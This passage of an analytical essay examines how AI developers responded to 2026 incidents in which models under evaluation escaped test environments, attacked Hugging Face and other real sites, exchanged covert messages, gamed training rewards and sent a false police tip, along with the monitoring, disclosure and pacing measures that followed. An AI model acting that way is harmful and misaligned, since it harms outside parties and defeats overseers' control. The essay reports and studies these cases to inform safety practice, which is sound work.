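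In early July the models' activity caused an outage. The people who handled it did not know how much the models had been communicating. They repaired the system and restarted the tests. Within days the models found another way to exchange messages. The US Air Force made a similar mistake when it continued its airborne alert flights after Palomares.

OpenAI changed much more after the attack on Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful work, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It also began to require automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes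 that the alert is false.

These rules closely match the failures in May and June, so they are good evidence of learning from one's own crisis. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The company was already using such monitoring on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests, and it took a serious incident for the company to apply it more widely.

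OpenAI also found causes in its training and test design. Training had rewarded some models for reaching their goals by unintended means. In the test behind the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another. OpenAI now trains models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it "might be the last one we get". Cohen's theory would predict caution from frightened leaders, but a company's public statement is weak evidence of what its leaders felt.

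### Anthropic and another company's scare

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, prompted, it says, by OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. The company stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review and had identified three incidents by the next day. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

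Anthropic's review is the clearest case of vicarious learning among the developers. Anthropic said it did the review because of another company's incident, and without that incident it might have kept using the faulty environment for months.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for problems of its own, and what it found prompted much of the later change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the disclosure also made clear the need to harden test environments against a model that tries to break out. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation, even though its own models had not needed to break out, because the way to the internet was open. Its own incidents prompted other changes, such as live monitoring that blocks a model from acting outside a test and new requirements for outside testers.

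Anthropic had also taken substantial precautions before any of this became known. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and began a company-wide security effort that eventually moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This counts against the claim that developers become careful only after a scare, just as Kennedy's order for coded locks before the Cuban crisis counts against the same claim about states. But Anthropic had not anticipated the danger in outside tests, where the incidents happened, so its security effort did not cover them.

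Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was partly wrong. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that view and concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue.

Closing the open connection would be enough if that were the only problem, but if the models were also reckless, Anthropic had to change its training and could expect similar behaviour elsewhere. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models still did so about 30 percent of the time.

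### Failures after the first disclosure

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a hacking test in which models again acted against real people and organizations. AISI found 19 such cases in 122 attempts, as quoted by Willison. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. Most of the cases involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI (2026) says two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

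AISI had little time to react to the news, and OpenAI's first report was about models escaping from a sealed environment, while AISI's environment was not meant to be sealed. Still, the announcement had shown what such models might do once online. AISI responded faster than OpenAI had. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, AISI noticed the activity on the fourth day of testing and contained it within about an hour.

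In October Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during other tests and everyday internal work. The New York Times, as quoted by Willison, reported that the models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. In July a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, which Anthropic took about two months to detect and report. The company then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its earlier changes had focused on hacking tests and high-risk training, but these failures happened mostly outside those areas.

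Outsiders found more cases involving OpenAI. In September, independent researchers reported that its models had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis and had attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation found unauthorized activity on its sites. These findings suggest that a company investigating itself can miss or leave out a good deal. They don't show that OpenAI ignored the lesson, because much of the activity came before the July announcement.

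### How lessons travel between developers

Public reports have worked best so far, since one led Anthropic to search its tests within two days. But companies largely decide for themselves what to publish. Google knew about its incidents in July and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. It said they did not warrant disclosure because its models had caused no harm and had stopped once they identified a target as real. That is a weak reason not to disclose them, because other developers could also learn from cases where a model stopped.

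Meta also confirmed its case after a press report. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague. Meta told Fortune that it would issue "a full retrospective", according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Public registers of AI incidents can't supply the missing details. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* records the case but notes that Meta had not confirmed which model was involved or what happened inside the affected company.

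Developers can also exchange information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. Anthropic attributed its review to OpenAI's public announcement, not to a warning through the Forum. The newer developers that most need such warnings had not joined by the time of the 2025 agreement.

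Testing companies may be a better route to newcomers. Anthropic told Irregular about the fault on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident involving its models. Irregular also planned to publish guidance on running such tests. Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to do the following:

- Block internet access by default and verify this before each test.
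- Check that the task can be solved.
- Tell the model which systems it may and may not touch.
- Monitor the test as it runs, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

A newer developer that hires one of these testers could benefit from the precautions without having had an incident. But one mistake by a shared tester can affect every customer, as it did in 2026.

Outside investigators can find what a company has missed, but only if the company gives them access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI, along with a third from Redwood Research, another safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they worked there for six days in total. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026), which excluded the activity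 in May that others later uncovered.

Anthropic agreed to a longer METR investigation lasting at least eight weeks and allowed its employees to share confidential information. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had already documented 44 incidents.

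### What the law requires

California's frontier AI law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify. The reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. Other developers could learn that an incident happened, but perhaps not enough about it to check their own systems.

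Officials can also demand information after an incident. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. Meta received a letter, released by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), with questions about its containment and monitoring. Such inquiries may reveal facts that a company would prefer to keep private, but they can also discourage disclosure, because a company can avoid the attention by staying silent about an incident.

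By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause others. Evaluators who had seen an incident at one company could check for the same fault at others, including newcomers with no experience of their own. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and in 2026 the same fault had affected four developers within months.

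### Redacted evidence and dismissed researchers

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

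Anthropic's reason is credible. The United States withheld coded locks from Pakistan partly because they might reveal information about its own weapons. But the redactions leave other developers and the public to trust METR's judgement on a question that affects everyone's safety. METR thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so that report was not an adequate substitute for the redacted material. If METR is right about the pace, developers have less time to learn from each incident before they train a more capable model.

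In October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

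The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to discipline people who mishandle secrets, even if they meant to improve safety. But the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Outside evaluators depend on employees who know where to look and will tell them. OpenAI's early warnings in May and June had also failed to reach the people who needed them, so the company should avoid making its staff more hesitant to speak up.

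### Pacing and the question of a changed goal

The companies' new monitoring and containment are simple learning because they help developers pursue the same goal more safely. The calls to slow down might be complex learning. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call.

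In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei does not want a general pause.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. The two companies agreed that pacing was needed but had not yet agreed on how to verify it.

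Critics think these plans serve the companies that proposed them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). A rich company that already has a safety team can meet testing requirements more easily, and a general slowdown could protect the leading companies' position. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gives this objection some support. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

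The objection is less convincing for the proposed waiting period, which would apply first to whoever had the strongest model and would give slower rivals time to catch up unless they had to wait too. SpaceXAI's support also doesn't fit the simple explanation that leaders are protecting themselves from challengers. A company that gains from a rule can still be right that the rule is needed.

The pauses of 2026 don't establish that any developer changed its goal. OpenAI stopped some training until it had better controls, then resumed parts of it. Anthropic did much the same. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that both companies had slowed or paused some work but neither was stopping. A developer that still wants to build the most capable model as soon as it safely can would behave the same way.

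A company would show that its goal had changed by giving something up even after its safety procedures allowed it to proceed. It might decide not to build a profitable system, or accept a binding limit that made it lose its lead. Altman and Brockman came close to stating such a goal when they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Most of the proposals depend on other developers or governments acting too, which is reasonable for a company that fears a less careful rival. But a company whose goal had not changed could make the same offer and expect others to refuse it. Observers could tell the difference if rivals accepted verifiable limits and the company then had to leave a stronger model unfinished.
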